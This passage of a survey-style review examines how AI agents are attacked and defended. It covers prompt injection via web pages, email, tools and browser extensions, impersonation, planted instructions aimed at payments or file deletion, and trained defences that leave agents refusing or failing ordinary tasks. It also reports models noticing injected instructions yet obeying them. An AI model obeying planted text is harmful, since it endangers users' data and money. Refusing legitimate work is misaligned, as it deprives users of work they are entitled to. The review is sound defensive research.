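Neither an ordinary user nor a web content injector would have access to the attack tools that TAMAS adds for both kinds of injection. The attacker also knew each agent's role and tools. A user might discover these by asking, but a web content injector would often have to guess. The figures for indirect injection are therefore especially hard to apply to a web content injector.

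Impersonation is a better guide to what an end user could achieve. Under TAMAS's formula for that attack, the attacker adds only a false claim of authority and no tools, yet the attack still succeeded about 80% of the time. TAMAS doesn't test indirect injection without added tools, so its results can't show how much of the web injector's success would remain without them.

Each model's result for one attack in one layout comes from 50 cases, which cover only five systems. Kavathekar and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 17.7% for GPT-4o's 8% rate under indirect injection. The averages also combine very different models. Under Magentic-One, indirect injection succeeded 15.6% of the time against the five closed models and 39.2% against the five open ones. The scoring seems sound for both kinds of injection because it used logs of tool calls, which agreed with human labels in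 every case the researchers checked.

A larger problem is that all ten models come from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's scores for GPT-6 Sol show the opposite pattern, with indirect injection succeeding far more often than direct. Those scores cover only one model, on a different test that did not measure a multi-agent system. But they suggest that the end user's advantage in TAMAS came from how developers trained models at the time, not from a lasting difference between the two positions. The effect of layout may last longer, because it depends partly on which agent can act.

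In TAMAS, Kavathekar et al. tested a hostile agent that only argued with the other agents, and it failed with every model and layout. He et al. found that persuasive wording helped an attacker who could alter messages, but that attacker could also rewrite the text after each attempt. A web content injector usually can't see the agents' replies, so they are closer to the agent that failed.

### Planted instructions on the live web

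A planted instruction does harm only if an agent visits the page, the agent's program passes the text to the model, the model follows the instruction, and the agent has a tool that can carry it out. Scans of the web measure how many people have planted instructions, but they can't show how many attacks succeeded.

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 snapshot in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches by hand to remove tutorials and news articles about injections. This left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million addresses. Adding results from two services that scan internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts (roughly, separate sites).

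These totals overstate the number of independent attackers. Only 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions, and one of them, meant to make a model repeat a fixed phrase indefinitely, appears on about half of the hosts. The most common template is a request for random numbers. About 4,000 instructions are meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to expose automated visitors and 1,500 to promote someone's reputation. Many of the people who placed them are site owners annoyed by AI crawlers, not thieves. But a search for known phrases misses unusual wording and most other languages, so the true number of instructions is probably higher.

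Google also searched Common Crawl, using its Gemini model to classify suspicious text before people reviewed it. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, requests for AI systems to stay away, and helpful notes for agents that summarise a page. A small number of pages tried to steal data, and others tried to make agents delete a user's files. Most looked like experiments by individual site owners, and Google saw few signs of the advanced methods that researchers have published. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't say how many there were. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, where strangers can post far more easily than on a company's website.

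Unit 42, which is part of Palo Alto Networks, a company that sells protection against these attacks, is more alarmed. It describes twelve cases, including pages that tried to make agents buy running shoes, donate money or subscribe to a paid plan. In one case, first reported in December 2025, a fraudulent advert for "military glasses" contained hidden text meant to get it past an AI reviewer. Unit 42 concludes that criminals are actively using web injection, but it knows of no confirmed success against an ad-checking agent in actual use.

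The most common aim in Unit 42's data was producing irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). These shares match 6, 3 and 2 cases out of 21, so the sample may be small. The company's article begins with a note telling AI agents not to follow the commands it discusses. A strict search for text that addresses agents would count this warning along with the attacks.

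More recently, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. This is further evidence of financial motives, and an agent with access to a wallet is a far more attractive target than one that can only summarise.

Check Point Research, part of another security vendor, counts prompts instead of web pages. Its detections of longer malicious texts rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, from an implied rate of about 0.2% of the prompts it observed to nearly 1%. Text on its way to a model is closer to an attack than text on a page that an agent may never visit. But the company uses length as a sign that the text came from outside content, and a long text typed by a user would look similar. A detection also doesn't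 show that a model obeyed the text.

#### How often models follow text from real pages

To estimate that step, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 planted instructions from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages in each of the four formats. The models followed the planted text in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The two closed models did so in 5 of 800 runs. Small open models were the most vulnerable, following it in 4.2% of runs overall and 8% of runs when they received plain text.

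That is far below the rates for indirect injection in TAMAS, where the attacker knew which tools the agents had and could name one. Most real attackers write for any agent that might read their text, which is often crude and may have nothing to do with the agent's task. The 1% assumed in the two calculations is therefore about right for ordinary planted text and a summarising model, but it could be much too low for a careful attacker who has tested their text against a particular product.

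In six runs, the model pointed out the malicious instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German as instructed. The test ended at the summary, and the models had no email account or wallet, so the 81 runs could show obedience to injected instructions but not theft.

The live-web evidence is thus strong that people plant instructions and fairly good that models sometimes follow them. It is weak on actual losses.

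### Colleagues, email senders and tool suppliers

Some attackers combine features of an end user and an injector. Like any end user, a low-privilege colleague has an account, can try repeatedly and is easy to identify. But as the ServiceNow case showed, the colleague can also act like an injector by leaving text for a higher-privilege employee's agent to read, and so use that employee's authority. In an OWASP scenario, an attacker uses an agent with access to several company systems to move from human resources data to finance data. A colleague is well placed to try this because they know what data the other department holds and what its requests usually look like.

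An email sender needs no account and, like a web content injector, depends on the victim's agent to read the text. Unlike the injector, the sender chooses the victim and roughly when the message arrives. They can send a new version every day, and an automatic reply may reveal whether the last one had any effect. EchoLeak shows the main limit, which is that the attacker still had to wait for the employee to ask Copilot a question that would retrieve the email.

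A tool supplier sees more than an end user or a web content injector. It receives the agent's arguments with each call to its tool, and it can vary what it sends back. In one OWASP scenario, an MCP server returns malicious context or tool details, which the agent accepts as part of the protocol. The supplier usually has a published name and customers to lose, which should deter a legitimate company but not someone who has taken over its server.

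Browser extensions can put an outsider even closer to the user's position. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes Manifold Security's research on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant ran any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicked, but it didn't check whether a person had made the click, so another installed extension could fake one and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. If the user had turned on a mode that lets Claude act without asking, this happened silently. The request appeared to come from the user, so the attacker didn't need to plant any text to influence the model.

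## Which defences address which threat and which attacker

A spending cap on the repair shop's ordering tool limits the harm from both a hostile customer and a stranger's web page, but a filter that scans web pages protects only against the stranger. The right defence therefore depends on who might attack, and most published defences assume an honest user. Wang and colleagues surveyed 41 of them and found that they broadly share the idea of keeping the agent's actions in line with what the user wants. None of the 41 protects availability, so they offer little against an attacker who traps an agent in an endless loop. Defences have generally performed worse under adaptive testing than their developers first claimed.

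### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers can train a model to put their own instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a tool result. Many do this by planting injected instructions in practice tasks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, a study of such training, write a typical reward as

$$r = \Phi_u\,(1-\Phi_a)$$

Here $\Phi_u$ is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 if it doesn't, and $\Phi_a$ is 1 if it carries out the attacker's task. The agent earns the reward only if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. An agent that gives up when it finds suspicious text scores 0, the same as one that obeys the attacker, so the score doesn't show which mistake needs correcting.

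This training addresses prompt injection, along with any tool misuse or goal manipulation that starts with an injection. It offers some protection against a hostile user, because the developer's rules outrank the user's request, but it offers little when the request breaks no stated rule.

In March 2026, Li and Zhao reported that defence training can leave an agent unable to do its job. They tested small models from before 2025 on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Two early training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, made the models fail at the first step, before they had read any outside text, in 46% to 77% of tasks. Models without defence training failed at that step in 2% to 3% of tasks. StruQ mostly led to malformed tool calls, and SecAlign to refusals. The software treated these failures as errors and retried, but the models failed the same way again.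 One SecAlign model, based on Mistral 7B, ran out of steps in 99% of tasks, up from 49.5%.

Defence training doesn't always break agents. Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign built on Llama 3.1 8B, failed at the first step in only 5% of tasks and ran out of steps about as often as Llama 3 8B without defence training. Li and Zhao also found that StruQ and SecAlign made Llama 3 8B refuse far fewer hostile prompts, but some of those prompts were direct requests for harmful content, which injection training isn't designed to catch.

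Defensive training seems to reduce task completion less on a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. The model completed 93.8% of AgentDojo's tasks before training, 84.5% after a method called SecOPD, and 92.8% after the method that He, Wang and colleagues propose. How well such training protects a model is harder to judge. OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS-20B to rank instructions, yet an automated search that rewrote its attack up to 248 times per task hijacked the model in 37 of 40 tasks.

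#### When more training attacks made agents easier to hijack

*PIPETTE* is the source of Zorz's November 2026 report that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. He, Wang and colleagues ran two existing attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against small models on 560 practice tasks and kept every injection that worked. They then retrained the models on each collection in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and receives the reward described above. In imitation, it learns to copy its own behaviour when there is no attack. They tested the retrained models with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 AgentDojo tasks. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack worked best, including results for the researchers' own attack tool.

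| Model | Source of training attacks | Attacks collected | Worst result after reinforcement learning | Worst result after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RL-Hammer | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISmith | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
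| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith found more attacks than RL-Hammer, but the model trained on its attacks was hijacked more often in three of four comparisons. Only one gap is large, at 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and the others are one or two tasks out of 40. Both models were trained, so the comparison doesn't show that training made either of them worse than no training.

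He, Wang and colleagues think the two older tools keep rewording a few tricks. Both tools reward variety, but they measure it by wording. PIPETTE sorts successful attacks by technique and gives its attacking model an extra reward for finding a new technique. The number of attacks can't be the problem, because PIPETTE's collection was the largest and gave the best results.

Their full method also trains the agent to check whether the latest tool result tries to redirect it, and whether each planned call serves the user's request. With Qwen3.6-27B, this cut the success rate of the 248-attempt search from 70% to 5%, compared with 30% for SecOPD. GPT-OSS-20B remained the most vulnerable of the three models tested this way, at 10%. A model with only four billion parameters wrote the attack text, so a stronger attacker might do better. However, Zorz notes that the researchers chose the 40 tasks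 because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

### Detectors

A detector reads text before it enters the context and flags or removes whatever looks like an attack. This relies on hostile text looking different from harmless text. In He, Wang and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-4B, a detector called PromptGuard reduced the success rate to 0% for two styles of fixed attack but left it at 31% for another, which an attacker who can try several styles will find.

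Detectors can also remove content the agent needs. *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) tested the detector PIGuard with Kimi K2.5, a 2026 model. On AgentDojo, PIGuard reduced attack success from 8.3% to 0.05%, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 90% to 59%. Completion fell much further, from 72% to 8%, on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 longer tasks in which web pages and files often contain instructions the agent should follow.

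Part of the reason is that many detectors discard an entire tool result when they flag any of it. False alarms also add up over a long task. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless results, and the mistakes are independent, an agent that reads 20 harmless results has only a 36% chance of avoiding a false alarm ($0.95^{20}$).

Detectors can help against goal manipulation when the planted text is recognisable. A classifier sharply reduced objective drifting in GPT-5.1, for example. Detectors are much weaker against communication poisoning, because a false recall notice about a brake part contains no instruction, and neither does the Mechanic's report of it. A developer can also scan what users type, but the appeal to speed that persuaded the invoice agent would look like an ordinary complaint.

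### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Some developers accept that a prompt injection may succeed and limit what the model can do afterwards. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted input, the system must make it impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. According to the paper, general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models. It therefore recommends narrower agents whose design rules out certain actions.

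CaMeL, a 2025 design, applies this idea by dividing the work between two models. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains how it separates control flow (which steps run, and in what order) from data flow (the values that pass between them). In the repair shop, it might work like this:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. The program scans the car, looks up the fault code, checks whether the part is in stock and reports back.
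2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a step requires understanding untrusted text, such as finding a part number in the manual, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model that has no tools.
3. The answer returns as a value, with a label that records where it came from and who may receive it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security policies. One policy might allow a customer's address to go only to approved suppliers.

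A sentence in the manual can't make this system send an email, because the program has no step for sending one. This protection is much stronger than training or detection because it doesn't depend on the attacker's wording, but it holds only if the quarantined model's answers never decide which step comes next. An attacker can still corrupt a value, for example by making the model return the wrong part number. The labels and policies are meant to limit that damage, but a policy that accepts any valid part number won't block a valid but wrong one.

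The system in *SPA* (2026) also plans before it reads, but it restricts the quarantined model further. That model has no memory of the plan and must reply in a format fixed for that step. If the format allows only a fault code, the attacker can cause a wrong code but can't pass on an instruction. A format with a free-text field gives the attacker more room to pass one on.

#### Why these designs do not stop a hostile user

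The privileged model treats the user's request as authoritative. If a customer asks for a free brake job or another customer's address, the model writes that into the program, and the interpreter runs it unless a separate policy forbids the step. The separation therefore protects an honest user from a web content injector but leaves the shop exposed to a malicious user. Most of the defences in Wang and colleagues' survey have the same limitation, and Zhang and Lu explicitly assume that the user, the agent's provider and outside service providers are all benign.

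According to He, Wang and colleagues, the agent's response should also differ. It can refuse a harmful request from a user, but it has to ignore an injected instruction and still use the text around it, because refusing everything would punish the victim.

#### What the separation costs

In many jobs, including the Mechanic's, an agent has to read something before it can plan. Wang and colleagues found that 34 of the 41 defences can't handle tasks in which the user authorises the agent to act on what it reads.

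In Zhang and Lu's tests, CaMeL cut the share of AgentDojo tasks that Kimi K2.5 completed from 90% to 43%, and with CaMeL the model completed no AgentDyn tasks. He, Wang and colleagues found a much smaller drop on AgentDojo, from 62% to 58% with Qwen3-4B. The models' abilities don't easily explain this gap, because GPT-4o mini started at a similar level to Qwen3-4B in Zhang and Lu's tests (67%) but fell to 32%. The two teams probably set up CaMeL or its policies differently, so neither result is a reliable estimate of how much CaMeL's design inherently reduces task completion.

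### Letting the trusted material grow

*ATrust* is a November 2026 proposal for an agent that has to act on what it reads. It begins by trusting only the user's request, $q$, and adds to the trusted material as the task proceeds:

$$\mathcal{E}_0 = q, \qquad \mathcal{E}_t = \operatorname{Append}(\mathcal{E}_{t-1}, \Delta\mathcal{E}_t)$$

$\mathcal{E}_t$ is what the system trusts after step $t$, and $\Delta\mathcal{E}_t$ is what it adds at that step. A small, specially trained model divides each tool result into pieces and labels each piece as related or unrelated to the task, given what the system already trusts. The system condenses the related pieces, adds them, and leaves out the rest, so the model doesn't have to detect which pieces are malicious.

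With Qwen3-Coder, a 2025 model, the defence reduced attack success on AgentDyn from 14.6% to 4.5%. It also raised the share of harmless tasks completed from 18% to 53%, perhaps because the agent had less clutter to read. On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 51.2% to 1.9%, and the completion rate barely changed. The defence used 9% to 16% more tokens in tests with GPT-4o.

Adaptive attacks weakened the defence. With GPT-4o mini on AgentDyn, standard attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time, but the rate rose to 12.1% when Zhang and Lu added a sentence vouching for the planted text. That was still far below the 50.2% rate without a defence, but the increase suggests that the small model guarding the boundary can be manipulated too.

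Another, more basic weakness is that relevant information can be false. A false recall notice about the exact part the Mechanic is replacing is highly relevant, so the system would likely admit it. This kind of defence should work best against instructions unrelated to the user's task and worst against falsehoods that fit it.

### Checking actions and plans against the request

Another approach lets the agent read freely but compares its proposed actions with the original request. Task Shield uses another model to check whether each tool call serves the user's task. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden. If the agent proposes the same call, the call probably came from something it read.

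In Wang and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o mini, tasks took 3.1 times as long with Task Shield and 1.9 times as long with MELON. In a newer test, DRIFT, which checks actions against the request and the tools used so far, reduced attack success on Kimi K2.5 from 8.3% to 0.6% on AgentDojo, but the agent completed only 46% of harmless tasks, about half as many as without DRIFT.

These checks catch actions that the user's task doesn't call for, but they are worse at catching an action that fits the task and rests on false information. In tests on AgentPI, a benchmark Wang and colleagues built to study this, Progent (a system of permission rules) and MELON nearly eliminated attacks that made an agent use the wrong tool. They were much less effective against attacks that changed an argument, made a condition appear true or distorted a calculation. For example, if the user says "order the part if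 the maker has recalled it", a false recall notice leads to an order that matches the request.

OWASP's recommended checks for goal manipulation include counting how often an agent tries to change its goals and requiring two agents to verify any change. Any such check needs a reference copy of the goal that the attacker can't reach, because comparing a poisoned plan with a summary of the same poisoned conversation would prove little. Keeping rules word for word when an agent summarises its history is an easy way to preserve such a copy, and it eliminated violations in Chen's compaction tests.

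Stored memories need their own controls because they can bring an altered goal back later. OWASP advises developers to record the source of each memory, separate users' sessions, delete old entries and keep snapshots to restore an earlier state. These measures use storage and reduce personalisation somewhat. Unlike a filter on incoming text, they also help with recovery.

### Limits on tools and arguments

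Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its job requires. Such limits, like a cap on seats per booking, work against both attackers because they apply regardless of why the agent makes a call. Prompt injection and goal manipulation may still succeed inside the model, but they can do less damage.

The limits have to cover the arguments passed to tools as well as the tools themselves. *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) recommends fixing the allowed destinations in the tool itself, so that an email tool might write only to addresses already on file. It also recommends keeping secrets out of the model's text. Software would fetch a short-lived access token when the tool is called, which should prevent an agent from accidentally passing the token to another agent in a message. OWASP also recommends limiting the rate of calls and granting access for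 one task, then revoking it.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, applies least privilege to combinations of three properties: the agent processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent should have no more than two of these in one session unless a person supervises it or the system has another reliable check. The repair shop could let one agent read parts forums and another place orders, but this would achieve little if the first agent's report passed straight to the second. The rule therefore has to apply to the whole chain of agents. Even an agent with only two of the properties can be dangerous. For example, an agent without access to sensitive systems or private data can still post something harmful if a web page contains instructions to do so.

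Safin and colleagues tested a limit of this kind in their four-agent chain. Before the Executor acted, software compared the proposed action and its scope with a list of permitted combinations. The compromised Validator still approved every unsafe action, but the Executor carried out none of them. The software never read the retrieved documents, so an attacker could not use their text to change how it checked actions. However, the researchers wrote both the list and the 60 test tasks, and an attacker who stayed within the permitted combinations would have passed the check.

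The main drawback is the work of writing rules that are strict enough to block the attack but loose enough to let the agent do its job. In Wang and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o mini, an agent defended by Progent completed fewer than 30% of harmless tasks. It ran faster than the undefended agent, but only because it refused so many tasks early.

### Human approval

A person who approves a tool call can consider things that no rule anticipated. OWASP recommends explicit approval for financial, medical and administrative actions. Human approval mainly defends against tool misuse, since a reviewer sees a proposed payment more easily than a gradual change in the goal behind it.

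Who should approve an action depends on the attacker. The user is a sensible choice when the attack comes from injected web content, because the user would be the victim. A hostile user will click "yes", so in that case the request has to go to someone who works for the application's owner.

Approval also works only if the reviewer can see what is happening and has time to think. The WhatsApp demonstration hid the stolen text off the side of the screen, and many users of the GitHub connector allowed every call. OWASP warns that an attacker could flood reviewers with low-priority requests until they approve a harmful one without reading it. It advises automating low-risk approvals, ranking the rest by risk and limiting how many each person receives. This makes approval more useful, but some calls then get no human review, and the attacker will look for a harmful action that the system ranks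 as low-risk.

Wang and colleagues found that 10 of the 41 defences rely on people to write policies or authorise actions. They leave open how willing and able users are to do this. Human approval seems most useful for a few expensive or irreversible steps, such as paying a new supplier.

### Signed messages and records of origin

Signing messages is the standard defence against tampering. An agent's software uses a secret key to compute a code from the message's contents, and the receiver checks the code to tell whether someone without the key forged or altered the message. Signing adds little overhead because it needs no extra model call.

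A signature shows that the sender held the key, but not that the message is true or that the sender was allowed to request the action. Signing therefore prevents forgery, but it doesn't stop an honest agent from relaying hostile content, as the Mechanic does with the false recall notice.

Safin and colleagues demonstrated a related limit by requiring every approval to carry a signed token, valid once and for one task, and then giving the attacker the signing key. Every unsafe action went through when the token check was the only defence, as with no protection, and none went through when the only defence was the list of permitted actions. This ablation was a single set of runs, and an attacker without the key would presumably have failed the token check, but it still shows why a system needs to check permission separately from identity.

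A record of origin addresses the honest relay. The program labels the recall claim with its source, such as "from an unfamiliar website", and keeps the label attached as agents summarise and forward the claim. The Shop Manager's software can then require confirmation from the manufacturer before it changes the customer's price. Software has to maintain the label because a model that drops the source from its summary would probably drop the warning too. Several designs in Wang and colleagues' survey use such labels to stop untrusted data from triggering high-privilege actions.

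If every message influenced by a web page is labelled untrusted, most of the shop's messages may soon carry the label, and the system must either block useful work or start ignoring the label. Labels also don't show whether a website's information is correct. If the attacker is the user, a record can correctly show that the request came from the user, but not what the user intends.

#### Judging the message itself

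Some defences are designed to assess the messages agents send one another. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on a model's attention patterns to recognise messages that were false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. They tested them on groups of agents running Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model. In a fully connected group answering physics questions, the success rate of the Agent-in-the-Middle attack fell from 94.6% to 23.5%. The study reports an accuracy loss of less than 2% without an attack, but its table shows error rates rising by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points.

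The system can also remove an agent if it flags more than 80% of that agent's messages over the last 20 questions. This rule caught every malicious agent in the tests. It would miss an agent that sent malicious messages only half the time, and an agent with a good record can be especially damaging when it starts sending false ones.

In Safin and colleagues' chain, the step that removed false claims of approval caught 97.2% of them. However, the Validator then approved 4.2% of unsafe tasks, up from none, perhaps because the obvious forgeries had been making it more likely to reject any task. The list of permitted actions blocked all the unsafe tasks that the Validator approved. The forged approvals were easy to spot, so subtler ones could get through more often.

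### Defences by threat and attacker

In the table, "blocks" means that correctly built software enforces the stated limit whatever the attacker writes. "Reduces" means that the attack is less likely to succeed, but new wording or a plausible falsehood may still work. "Contains" means that the attack may still influence a model but can do less damage.

| Defence | Prompt injection | Tool misuse | Goal manipulation | Communication poisoning | Hostile end user | Web content injector |
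|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training to rank instructions | Reduces | Reduces, if injected text causes it | Reduces | Little effect on false claims | Reduces, where a developer's rule applies | Reduces |
| Detectors | Reduces | Reduces, if injected text causes it | Reduces | Little effect on false claims | Reduces, if they scan user input | Reduces |
| Separate planning and reading (CaMeL) | Contains | Blocks unplanned calls; bad values may pass | Blocks changes to the plan | Contains | No protection without separate policies | Blocks unplanned actions |
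| Adaptive trust boundary (*ATrust*) | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Little effect on relevant falsehoods | No protection | Reduces |
| Checks against the user's request | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Little effect on false claims | No protection | Reduces |
| Limits on tools and arguments | Contains | Blocks calls outside the limits | Contains | Contains | Blocks calls outside the limits | Blocks calls outside the limits |
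| Human approval | Contains | Reduces | Little effect on gradual changes | Contains | Reduces, if the owner's staff approve | Reduces |
| Signed messages | No effect | No effect | No effect | Blocks forgery, not honest relays | Blocks forged messages only | No effect |
| Records of origin with a policy | Contains | Reduces | Reduces, especially through memory | Reduces | Little effect | Reduces |
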